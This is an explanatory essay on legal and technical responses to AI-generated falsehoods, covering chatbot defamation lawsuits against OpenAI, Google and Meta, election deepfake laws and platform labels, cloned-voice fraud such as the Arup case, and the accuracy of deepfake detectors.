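Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to teach much, and notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the case worth revisiting for what it left unresolved. Riehl was a very unusual chatbot user because he had the real document in front of him and knew Walters well. Even so, he testified that he briefly suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user would have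 thought so, but someone who didn't know Walters would have had much less reason to doubt that such a lawsuit existed.

### Wolf River Electric and Robby Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges much stronger facts. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers explained that Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The company blames Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and says that none of the pages they cited contained the claim.

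If this is right, readers believed the statement about Wolf River and the company lost business as a result, neither of which happened in Walters's case. In a letter sent with the lawsuit, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. No court has yet ruled on whether the overviews were defamatory. Google moved the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to the state court because Google had acted too late.

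Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker, has sued two companies, including Meta in April 2025, alleging that Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August on undisclosed financial terms and took him on as an adviser. Two months later, *The Wall Street Journal* noted that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

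Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements, including false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the ruling does not decide whether Google defamed anyone.

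That low standard helped Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The figure is very probably another invention, since a chatbot normally has no access to records of other people's conversations, but Adams would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Starbuck also described a person whom a Google AI tool had convinced that he had joined the riot.

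Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it. Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Cason had also ruled only after seeing evidence about the warnings and about Riehl, while Adams had no evidence about how prominent Google's warnings were, what they said, or who saw them. And unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained. Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams did not know exactly what the letters said, but found it possible that the responsible staff knew of the falsehoods and did nothing.

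Section 230, another common defence for internet companies, was not at issue in the ruling. This 1996 federal law protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not cover AI-generated content. That seems right for an invented accusation, because the company's own system, not a user, composed it.

### A German ruling on AI Overviews

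In January 2026, people who searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam" read in a Google AI Overview that the firm had a reputation for dubious practices and subscription traps. The publisher and a related company said that the program had mixed them up with unconnected businesses. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

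The court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a search result, so Google could not use the legal protections for companies that only host or link to other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) summarises the reasons: the overview used its own words, it contained claims found in no source, and its victims would otherwise have no remedy. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

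The overview carried the heading "Overview with AI", which told readers how it was made. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the judges rejected this argument, finding that nothing in the overview suggested its content was unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a view closer to Google's, holding that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). But that case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly conflict over false accusations. Unlike the plaintiff in *Walters*, the Munich plaintiffs sought an injunction, which German law allows against a false statement without proof of negligence or malice, the hardest things for an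 American plaintiff to show.

### Whether a general warning is enough

There is a good case for giving weight to a warning that a chatbot "may be wrong". Courts read statements in context, and OpenAI cited rulings in which hedged language or a disclaimer about accuracy defeated a defamation claim. A warning also encourages readers to check. The think tank AEI argues that the result in *Walters* rewards AI companies for disclosing their products' faults. Errors are also hard to prevent. OpenAI's expert testified that a developer could not feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers as the program writes them. If companies had to pay for every false sentence, they might make their chatbots refuse to discuss living people.

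According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters' lawyers replied that OpenAI supplies ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people do not read research tools as fiction. This is a serious difficulty for chatbot companies, which want people to rely on the answers enough to keep using the product, but not so much that a false answer counts as a statement of fact.

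A general warning also appears with every answer, so readers can't use it to work out which ones to doubt. Even someone who takes the warning seriously may have good reason to act on an accusation. Suppose a dishonest solar installer would cost a customer $10,000, and an honest rival charges $200 more. If the customer thinks the accusation has a one in ten chance of being true, the expected loss from staying with the accused installer is $1,000, so it is sensible to choose the rival. The accused company then loses the sale even though the customer thought the chatbot was probably wrong.

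Many people check a claim by searching Google, which is where Wolf River's customers say they found the accusation, though a call to the attorney general's office would have cleared the company. Readers also leave out the warning when they repeat what they have learned. Someone who hears from a neighbour that the state sued a company may never learn that the information came from a chatbot. American defamation law has traditionally held people responsible for passing on a rumour even if they call it one, and it is hard to see why a standing notice should protect a company more.

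A general warning should therefore count as evidence of how readers understood an answer, but not as a complete defence. It deserves most weight in a case like Riehl's, where the program had also just told him it could not read the document. Goldman observes that if general warnings were enough on their own, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

### Labels on a fake recording

A label can do much more for the victim of a defamatory deepfake. A fake security-camera video might show a named shopkeeper setting fire to a rival's shop. People would believe it because it looks like a recording, and a recording is evidence that something happened. With a clear notice that the scene is AI-generated and never took place, the video is no longer evidence of arson and no longer amounts to an accusation.

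Labeling a written accusation "AI-generated" does not refute it, because the accusation never depended on being a recording and may still be true. The written equivalent of the notice on the video would be a correction of the particular claim, such as "the attorney general has never sued this company". Viewers could also take a video labeled only "AI-generated" for a reconstruction of a real crime. The experiments with a fake confession suggest that even a specific notice may remove only part of the damage.

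### Checking and correcting claims

An output classifier that reads only the text would give "the attorney general sued Wolf River" the same score whether or not the lawsuit existed. But it could detect sentences that accuse a named person or company of wrongdoing and send them for a further check before the user sees them.

Checking whether a chatbot's statement about a person is false requires precision. Sergii Grybniak, who sold crypto assets, sued Google and X over AI answers stating that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a US financial regulator had accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A sample answer from X's chatbot attributed the fraud finding to both the regulator and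 a court, and apparently only the attribution to a court was wrong. The same post counts Grybniak's lawsuits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts.

A program can compare each accusation with the pages the answer cites. This check should have caught the claims in Munich that appeared in no source, and the claim about Wolf River if Wolf River's account is correct. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented its sources, which is even easier to detect because the program can check whether a cited page exists. The method works less well when a source is mistaken, or when an accurate source describes someone else with a similar name. In an earlier lawsuit, *Battle v. Microsoft*, the plaintiff complained that an AI answer had merged documents about two people with similar names.

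A complaint gives the company something specific to check. In Grünecker's reading, the Munich judgment imposes no general duty to monitor output, but suggests that a company may have to compare a disputed answer with its sources once someone objects, even if the error is not obvious. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and say that a search eight days later still produced much the same text. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. This is a much better remedy than a general warning because it corrects the mistake readers are likely to make.

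Blocking a false claim after a complaint is harder than removing a known image. A chatbot may phrase the accusation differently each time, so hash matching doesn't work and a filter has to recognise the meaning. Refusing every question about the person is simpler, but it also hides true information and affects everyone with the same name. The company also has to investigate whether the claim is false, since a business that really did settle a fraud case could send the same complaint. Court records will often show whether it is. In the United States, a complaint can also help a public figure prove actual malice, because a company can't easily deny knowing about an error that somebody has reported with evidence.

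Past answers are hard to correct because each user gets a separate one. A newspaper can print a correction where many of the original readers will see it. Walters and Riehl re-entered the prompts the day after the false answer and could not reproduce it. 報新聞 therefore advises people to take screenshots before they report an error. A company can correct future answers, and a website can fix a mistaken page that a chatbot relied on. But earlier readers will learn of the correction only if the company uses its conversation records to contact them.

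### Copies outside the chat

A watermark adds little inside a chatbot, where the reader already knows what produced the text. It is more useful after someone pastes a chatbot's accusation into a forum post or customer review, where readers may think a person with first-hand knowledge wrote it. Readers who found the watermark would have a reason to ask for a source, and it could help the victim show which company's system wrote the accusation.

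Text watermarks need a fairly long passage, but an accusation may be only one sentence, and paraphrasing can remove the mark. The company's records may be better evidence of what its chatbot wrote and which prompts led to it. Google suggests that Starbuck's prompts manipulated its AI into "admitting" a bias against him, and a complete record of those conversations could show whether that is true.

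## Political fakes and the label as a cure

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put the word "parody" in the title, and the video carried a disclaimer that sounds or images were digitally generated. Elon Musk reposted the video on X the same day without mentioning the parody label or the disclaimer. The video got more than 100 million views, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), a court filing by opponents of the laws that followed.

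California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed three bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued over two of them minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

A political fake of this sort seems ideal for a label because its harm is almost entirely provenance-defined. It gives voters a false belief about Harris only if they think she spoke those words; otherwise they have only heard Kohls's opinion of her. Both California laws that Kohls challenged used labels, but a federal judge ruled against both in 2025, in one case partly because of the label.

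### Three election laws

Kohls also challenged an older law in Minnesota. The three laws in his lawsuits cover similar fakes but treat labels and satire very differently.

| | California AB 2839 | California AB 2655 | Minnesota section 609.771 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | People who share election material | Platforms with at least a million Californian users | Anyone who shares a deepfake |
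| What it covers | Digitally made or altered media that falsely appears authentic and is likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Much the same material, once somebody reports it | Realistic fakes of a person, shared without consent shortly before an election or party convention to hurt a candidate or sway the result |
| What it requires | Not sharing it | Removal within 72 hours near an election, a label at other times | Not sharing it |
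| Satire and parody | Allowed with a prescribed disclaimer | Exempt | No express exemption |
| Who can enforce it | The government, or anyone who receives the fake | Candidates, officials and government lawyers | Government lawyers, the person depicted, or a candidate whom the fake injures |

Under AB 2839, a label protected only satirists, broadcasters and candidates who faked themselves. Anyone else who made a serious deepfake of a candidate broke the law even if it carried a disclaimer. Under AB 2655, a label ("This video has been manipulated and is not authentic") was mainly for reported fakes outside the last 120 days before an election. Within that period, platforms generally had to remove reported fakes. AB 2355, the third bill that Newsom signed that day, was the only one of the three to rely on labels alone. It requires political committees to disclose when they have used AI to make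 or substantially alter an advertisement.

### Platform immunity and AB 2655

Judge John Mendez struck down all of AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*. The law would have let candidates sue a platform for leaving up a user's video or failing to label it, but Section 230, the federal immunity for websites, overrides conflicting state laws.

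The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble, but leaves their free speech claims undecided. Alliance Defending Freedom notes that California has also agreed not to enforce it against other online services. The state appealed on 19 September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December. So far, the case concerns who must act on a fake, not whether requiring a label is fair.

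### Free speech and AB 2839

That second issue decided the challenge to AB 2839, which applied to speakers as well as platforms. California had a respectable case, arguing that the law reached only media presented as an authentic record of events. Satirists could still publish if they disclosed the manipulation, a requirement the state compared to campaign finance disclosures. Its expert added that deepfakes spread too quickly and are too memorable for a government to correct afterwards. The Harris video supports the argument for a built-in notice. Kohls had labelled it voluntarily, but Musk's repost carried no such warning. A notice inside the picture would probably have survived the repost.

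In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez agreed that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threaten it, citing the fake Biden robocalls of 2024. But both sides accepted that the law had to pass at least *strict scrutiny*, which required California to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means of serving that interest. Mendez held that California had not done so.

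AB 2839 punished only fakes that could hurt a candidate, not those that could help one, which the judge considered viewpoint discrimination. The law also didn't fit the old exceptions to free speech protection for defamation and fraud. Fraud requires that someone relied on the falsehood and was harmed by it, and defamation law lets the injured person sue. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and let any recipient sue, even over a repost.

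Mendez also thought California had less restrictive options. It could forbid demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote, let only injured candidates sue, or pay for public education. The challengers' expert pointed to fact-checks by X's users and by Grok as remedies that already worked at scale, and Mendez found that the state had offered no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

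The required disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many of the videos. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". When California offered to drop the size requirement, he replied that the remaining rule made little sense as a way to protect voters, because it would single out satire for labelling and leave more deceptive material unlabelled.

He also found the law too vague. An AI-generated video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video.

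The judge's trust in counter-speech is the least convincing part of the ruling. In the experiments with fictional politicians, deepfakes kept much of their influence even after a specific warning, and many viewers will never see a fact-check that appears later. But this evidence also weakens California's argument for disclaimers. It better supports an outright ban, which is even harder to defend under the First Amendment.

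The rest of the ruling is stronger, and it helps explain why labelling, the obvious remedy, ran into trouble. In constitutional law, "content-based" describes a law that applies to speech because of its topic or message, which is a different idea from content-defined harm. Election deepfakes do their harm through false provenance, but a legislature that wants labels only on the dangerous ones has to describe them by subject and likely effect, which makes the law content-based. A rule for all AI-made media would avoid this difficulty but require labels on a huge amount of harmless material. It would still compel people to speak, and Mendez held that compelled disclosure outside commercial speech faces strict scrutiny even when the disclosure is purely factual.

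His order protects only Kohls and two other plaintiffs, the satire site The Babylon Bee and the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert. The appeal briefs cover only AB 2655, so the ruling on AB 2839 apparently stands.

### Minnesota and Montana

In Minnesota the same video led to a different result. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not challenge the state's law because it did not apply to him. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and his "parody" label took the video outside that definition, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Mary Franson, a state legislator, had shared Musk's unlabelled post, and the court thought the law arguably covered that. Sharing the video without the label may therefore be a crime, even though Kohls could lawfully post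 it with one.

Mendez had read California's similar definition the other way, because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. Minnesota's reading is more favorable to satirists and gives them a reason to label their work even without a requirement to do so. It offers less protection to someone who shares a joke in good faith and forgets to label it, although the law also requires an intent to hurt a candidate or influence the election.

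The Eighth Circuit refused to block the law temporarily because Franson, who had voted for it, waited 16 months to sue. The court did not decide whether the law violates free speech. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state can keep enforcing the law in the meantime. The court later denied a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

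X's suit has not produced a ruling on free speech either. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December 2025 a judge found X had not shown the law could harm it. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that X amended its complaint and that Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution.

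One of the state's experts submitted a declaration arguing that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. The trial judge excluded the declaration, which cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented.

Montana's law is a closer test of labels, because it required disclosure on deepfake campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state, and the committee sued. On 16 September 2026, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The judge reasoned, much as Mendez had, that protecting elections is a compelling interest but that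 the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as covering negative advertisements, so it had the same weakness as California's: it did not cover flattering fakes. None of these rulings decides whether requiring a small, neutral label on every realistic election fake would be constitutional.

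### Meta's labels

The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so platforms have more freedom to choose a rule. Meta's first attempt at one depended on the technology used. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of Joe Biden edited from real footage. In the original, Biden puts an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest and kisses her on the cheek. The edit repeated the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile.

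Meta left the clip up, because its rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they had not said. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the clip did not break the rule, but called the rule incoherent. It urged Meta to specify the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with elections, and to cover fake audio and fake actions, whether or not they were made with AI. It also recommended labeling fakes instead of removing them when they broke no other rule.

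Meta accepted much of this advice, but its main label still depended on whether AI had been used. In April 2024 it announced a "Made with AI" label for images. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) recounts that users objected when the label appeared on photographs they had used AI tools on for minor edits, such as extending the background. Meta renamed the label "AI info". In September 2024 it moved the label into a menu for items that people had only edited with AI, and kept it in view on items generated with AI. Separately, Meta's 2024 rules came much closer to what the Board wanted by providing for a more prominent label on any digitally altered item with a high risk of deceiving the public about something important.

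Sorting by the amount of AI editing is flawed because a small edit can mislead people badly. Leibowicz imagines a real speech by Biden in which AI has changed a single word into a profanity. That would count as a small edit, while an AI-generated picture of a cat in a hat would keep its visible label.

Labels based on process still have some merit, because a company can read "AI was used" from a file's metadata. It has to judge for itself whether an item is misleading, and many people don't trust it to do so. Disclosure is also popular with platforms. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied 40 platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Most of those rules extended existing content bans to AI output or dealt with disclosure.

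### Real footage with a false caption

The Biden clip was made without AI, and some deceptions don't even need editing. Suppose a user posts genuine footage of officials emptying ballot boxes in another country in 2019, with the caption "Phoenix, last night". A synthetic-media detector would correctly classify the video as not made by AI, but viewers would still come away with a false belief about an American election. A "no AI detected" notice could make the deception more effective, since viewers in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues already trusted posts like this one more when other posts carried AI labels.

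Neither AB 2839 nor AB 2655 would have covered this post, because both applied only to digitally created or modified media. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) also covered media shared with a false account of its source, location or time, if the post was likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm. It generally allowed satire unless it caused significant confusion about authenticity, and Senator Amy Klobuchar said that Musk's post of the Harris video violated the policy. But X stated that it would not label or remove a post when it could not reliably determine that the context was false, and determining this is usually the difficult part with miscaptioned footage.

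Content credentials attached at capture can help check the caption, because the camera's signed record can include the device, the time and sometimes the place. A signed date in 2019 would refute "last night", and a signed location elsewhere would refute "Phoenix". The record would not show whether the officials were committing fraud or following ordinary procedure. It also can't rule out staging, and a camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake will sign that recording too. Most old footage has no such record, so an earlier copy with its original caption is often better evidence.

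### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

The opposite problem arises when people refuse to believe something authentic. When Biden announced on X in July 2024 that he was ending his campaign, conspiracy theories spread about whether the signature on his letter was real, as Leibowicz describes. The following month, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-generated. The photograph was genuine, and many other people had filmed the same crowd.

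Politicians can benefit from such claims. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real political scandals and then saw hypothetical responses from the politicians. Falsely dismissing a story as misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent when the story was a written report, but was largely ineffective against video. The video finding may not last, because it depends on people's trust in video, and realistic fakes have since become much easier to make. A mistaken warning had already led some viewers to discount the genuine recording of the fictional official John Carter.

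A capture credential is more useful against a false claim that AI made a recording than against a false caption. If a recording of a politician taking a bribe has a valid camera signature and no later edits, the claim that AI made it becomes very hard to defend. The politician can still say that the clip leaves out what happened before, or that an actor played the part. A whistleblower may also have to remove the credential, because the device and time details could reveal who was filming.

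While few cameras attach credentials, the lack of one is weak evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose a disputed recording is equally likely to be genuine or fake, that 2% of genuine recordings carry credentials, and that no fakes do. Finding no credential lowers the chance that the recording is genuine from 50% to only 49.5%. If 90% of genuine recordings carried credentials, finding none would lower it to about 9%. Wider use would therefore make credentials more useful against fakes, but it would also give a guilty politician a better excuse for dismissing a real recording from an old phone.

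## Cloned voices in fraud and impersonation

A finance director might routinely tell a member of staff, "Please make this transfer today," but the same words from an impostor can cost a company millions. Nearly all of the harm is defined by provenance, because it depends on who is speaking.

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million this way in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a "secret transaction", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. He suspected fraud, but the fraudsters then drew him into a video meeting with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues, some of whom he knew. Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his suspicions and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud about a week later when he checked with head office. Police received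 a report on 29 January and had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press (2024) covered the case the following week.

Arup said the criminals used fake voices and images but did not compromise any of its internal systems, MyJoyOnline reports. Hong Kong police did not think the video was generated in real time, so the deepfakes might well have failed to answer an unexpected question. The employee seems to have treated the meeting as a check on the email, but the email's senders had also arranged the meeting.

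The best-known political case happened in the same month. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like Joe Biden's. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the call used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, prosecutors alleged, suggested that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. That claim is false no matter who makes it, but Biden's supporters had much more reason to believe it when it seemed to come from him.

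Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising the calls. In May 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, proposed a $6 million fine, its first in a case involving generative AI, according to Fortune. The commission imposed the fine that September. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million, as WBUR (2024) reported. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every state charge, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

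The fine and the acquittal concerned different offences, and neither depended on proof that the voice was synthetic. The FCC based the fine on a law against misleading caller ID, because the calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The jury had to decide whether Kramer had suppressed votes or impersonated a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not approved it, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody knows which of these arguments mattered.

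### Deception, false identity and artificial voices

American fraud law applies whether or not anyone used AI. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property through lies told over a phone line or the internet, even if the scheme fails. A victim who sues for fraud generally has to show that they relied on the lie and lost something as a result. The Arup scheme would meet both tests, but the Biden call would probably meet neither, because Kramer was not trying to get money or property from the voters.

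The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a separate rule, in force since April 2024, against posing as a government body, a business, or an officer of either. The rule depends on who the caller claims to be, so it makes no difference whether the voice is a clone or a human imitation. It can cover a caller who pretends to be a company's finance chief, but not one who pretends to be a man's daughter.

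In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals, citing AI deepfakes. It also asked whether the rule should apply to companies that supply the tools. The latest public step appears to be a hearing notice, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. The extension was apparently still a proposal in early December 2026.

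Unlike the other two laws, the FCC's robocall limits depend on how the voice was made. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Eighteen days after the Biden call, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Inside Global Tech (2024) explains that telemarketers therefore need written consent before using an AI voice, even if a live agent is controlling it. The FCC announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal", but JD Supra points out that the ruling is narrower, because it only applies the existing restrictions.

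A shop can break these limits with an openly artificial voice that truthfully announces a sale. The call deceives nobody, but the 1991 law also exists to spare people unwanted automated calls. The FCC's ruling carries less weight in court since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not follow the agency's reading of the Act. Judges would probably agree with this reading anyway, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

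The table applies the three laws to calls that reach an American mobile phone without the recipient's consent.

| Call | Fraud law | FTC impersonation rule | FCC robocall limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of a finance chief's voice orders a transfer to a thief | Applies | Applies | Apply |
| A clone of a daughter's voice asks her father for money | Applies | Does not apply | Apply |
| A human mimic poses as the father's bank to get his savings | Applies | Applies | Do not apply |
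| An openly artificial voice truthfully advertises a shop's sale | Does not apply | Does not apply | Apply |

The daughter may also have a claim over the use of her voice under the likeness laws, whether or not her father is deceived.

### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses reported to it. Businesses lost just over $30 million to AI-related email compromise, which includes fake payment orders from executives. That is about 1% of the $3 billion in reported losses to all email compromise, and not much more than Arup lost in a single fraud. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which fraudsters may clone a relative's voice and pretend the relative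 is in trouble.

These figures probably miss many cloned voices. According to PPC Land, the FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, and a victim who never recognised a clone had no reason to. But the $893 million total also covers much besides voice cloning. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and many of those involve AI-written messages or fake celebrity videos. A complaint might mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a supposed AI trading program. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the actual losses to cloned voices.

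Impersonation scams in general are much more common than those that use cloned voices. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't involve a voice.

### Judging the words and the voice

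Secrecy, sudden urgency and a new bank account can be signs of fraud, and the Arup employee became suspicious when he read about a secret transaction. But real companies also keep takeovers secret and pay suppliers in a hurry. An output classifier that looks for forbidden content would not flag "please make this transfer today". A program designed to recognise scams could do better, but no program can distinguish a routine request from an impostor's exact copy by the words alone.

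Listeners also struggle to tell AI voices from human ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on 16 clips of four scam scripts, each read by human and AI voices in a calm and an urgent version. The participants identified the type of voice correctly only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The exact score means little with so few listeners and only two human speakers, but the design is more instructive. Every clip was a scam script, so a listener who correctly identified all eight human voices and trusted them would still have trusted eight scam calls.

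A much larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), was more encouraging about people's ability to recognise fake voices, but found a worrying rise in their tendency to doubt real ones. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players recognised 71.2% of fake clips, close to the 72.9% in a similar study from 2021, but only 61.3% of those from commercial voice generators, which are easy for fraudsters to use. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1% between the two studies.

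Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real recordings. That is plausible, but the two studies used different clips, including the genuine ones, and this difference could explain part of the fall. Players also knew that about half the clips were fake, while someone answering an ordinary phone call has no such warning. A father who has learned to distrust every voice might hang up on a daughter who really needs help.

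### Detectors outside the laboratory

The best synthetic-media detectors now catch far more fake audio than people do. Podonos's independent leaderboard tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, report that the top two detectors in the October 2026 round were both the company's and made three errors each. They classified 99.93% of clips correctly and flagged about 0.1% of real speech as fake. Buyers can't assume that every commercial product performs this well, because another detector on the same leaderboard flagged 53.7% of the real speech it accepted for analysis.

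The Podonos clips are studio recordings in common file formats. Podonos has also made versions that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but it had published no results for them when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote. They report that one of their detectors stayed above 99.6% accuracy on a public test set with simulated telephone conditions and *codecs*, the programs that compress sound for transmission. Compression can remove the faint traces that detectors look for, and *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as a recurring problem for detectors trained on clean audio.

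Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, measured how much worse detectors of synthetic speech perform on audio sent over real services. They played real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other platforms and recorded the output. They report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech. Guessing gives 50%. A detector trained only on the original files had a rate of 5.4% on such files but 13.8% on transmitted speech. Training it on matched pairs of original and transmitted speech reduced the rate on transmitted speech to 6.8%. Detectors trained on older public collections averaged 34% to 49% on speech sent over the platforms.

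Detectors do even worse on recordings that people have posted online. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real and fake speech by 180 public figures, collected from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. One research detector had an equal error rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory test and 49.4% on these recordings. Other detectors that were nearly perfect in the laboratory also had rates between 40% and 50%. Many of them had been trained on fakes made in 2019 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about outdated training than about the best commercial products, which the paper did not test. Different training data helped, but the best of the eight training sets compared still gave an error rate of 28%.

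Compression can also cause detectors to mistake real callers for fakes. Some developers train detectors on speech that has passed through AI-based codecs. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that one form of this training leads detectors to associate the codec's traces with fake speech, which makes them more likely to flag genuine compressed speech. The problem will grow if more phone and meeting services adopt such codecs.

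An audio watermark would cause far fewer false alarms, because human speech should very rarely match one by chance. But the generator has to add the watermark, and the fraudster chooses the generator. Anyone can download a voice-cloning model such as F5-TTS, which is in the Podonos test set, and produce speech without a watermark. A legal duty to mark AI output, like the EU's, does not stop criminals from doing this.

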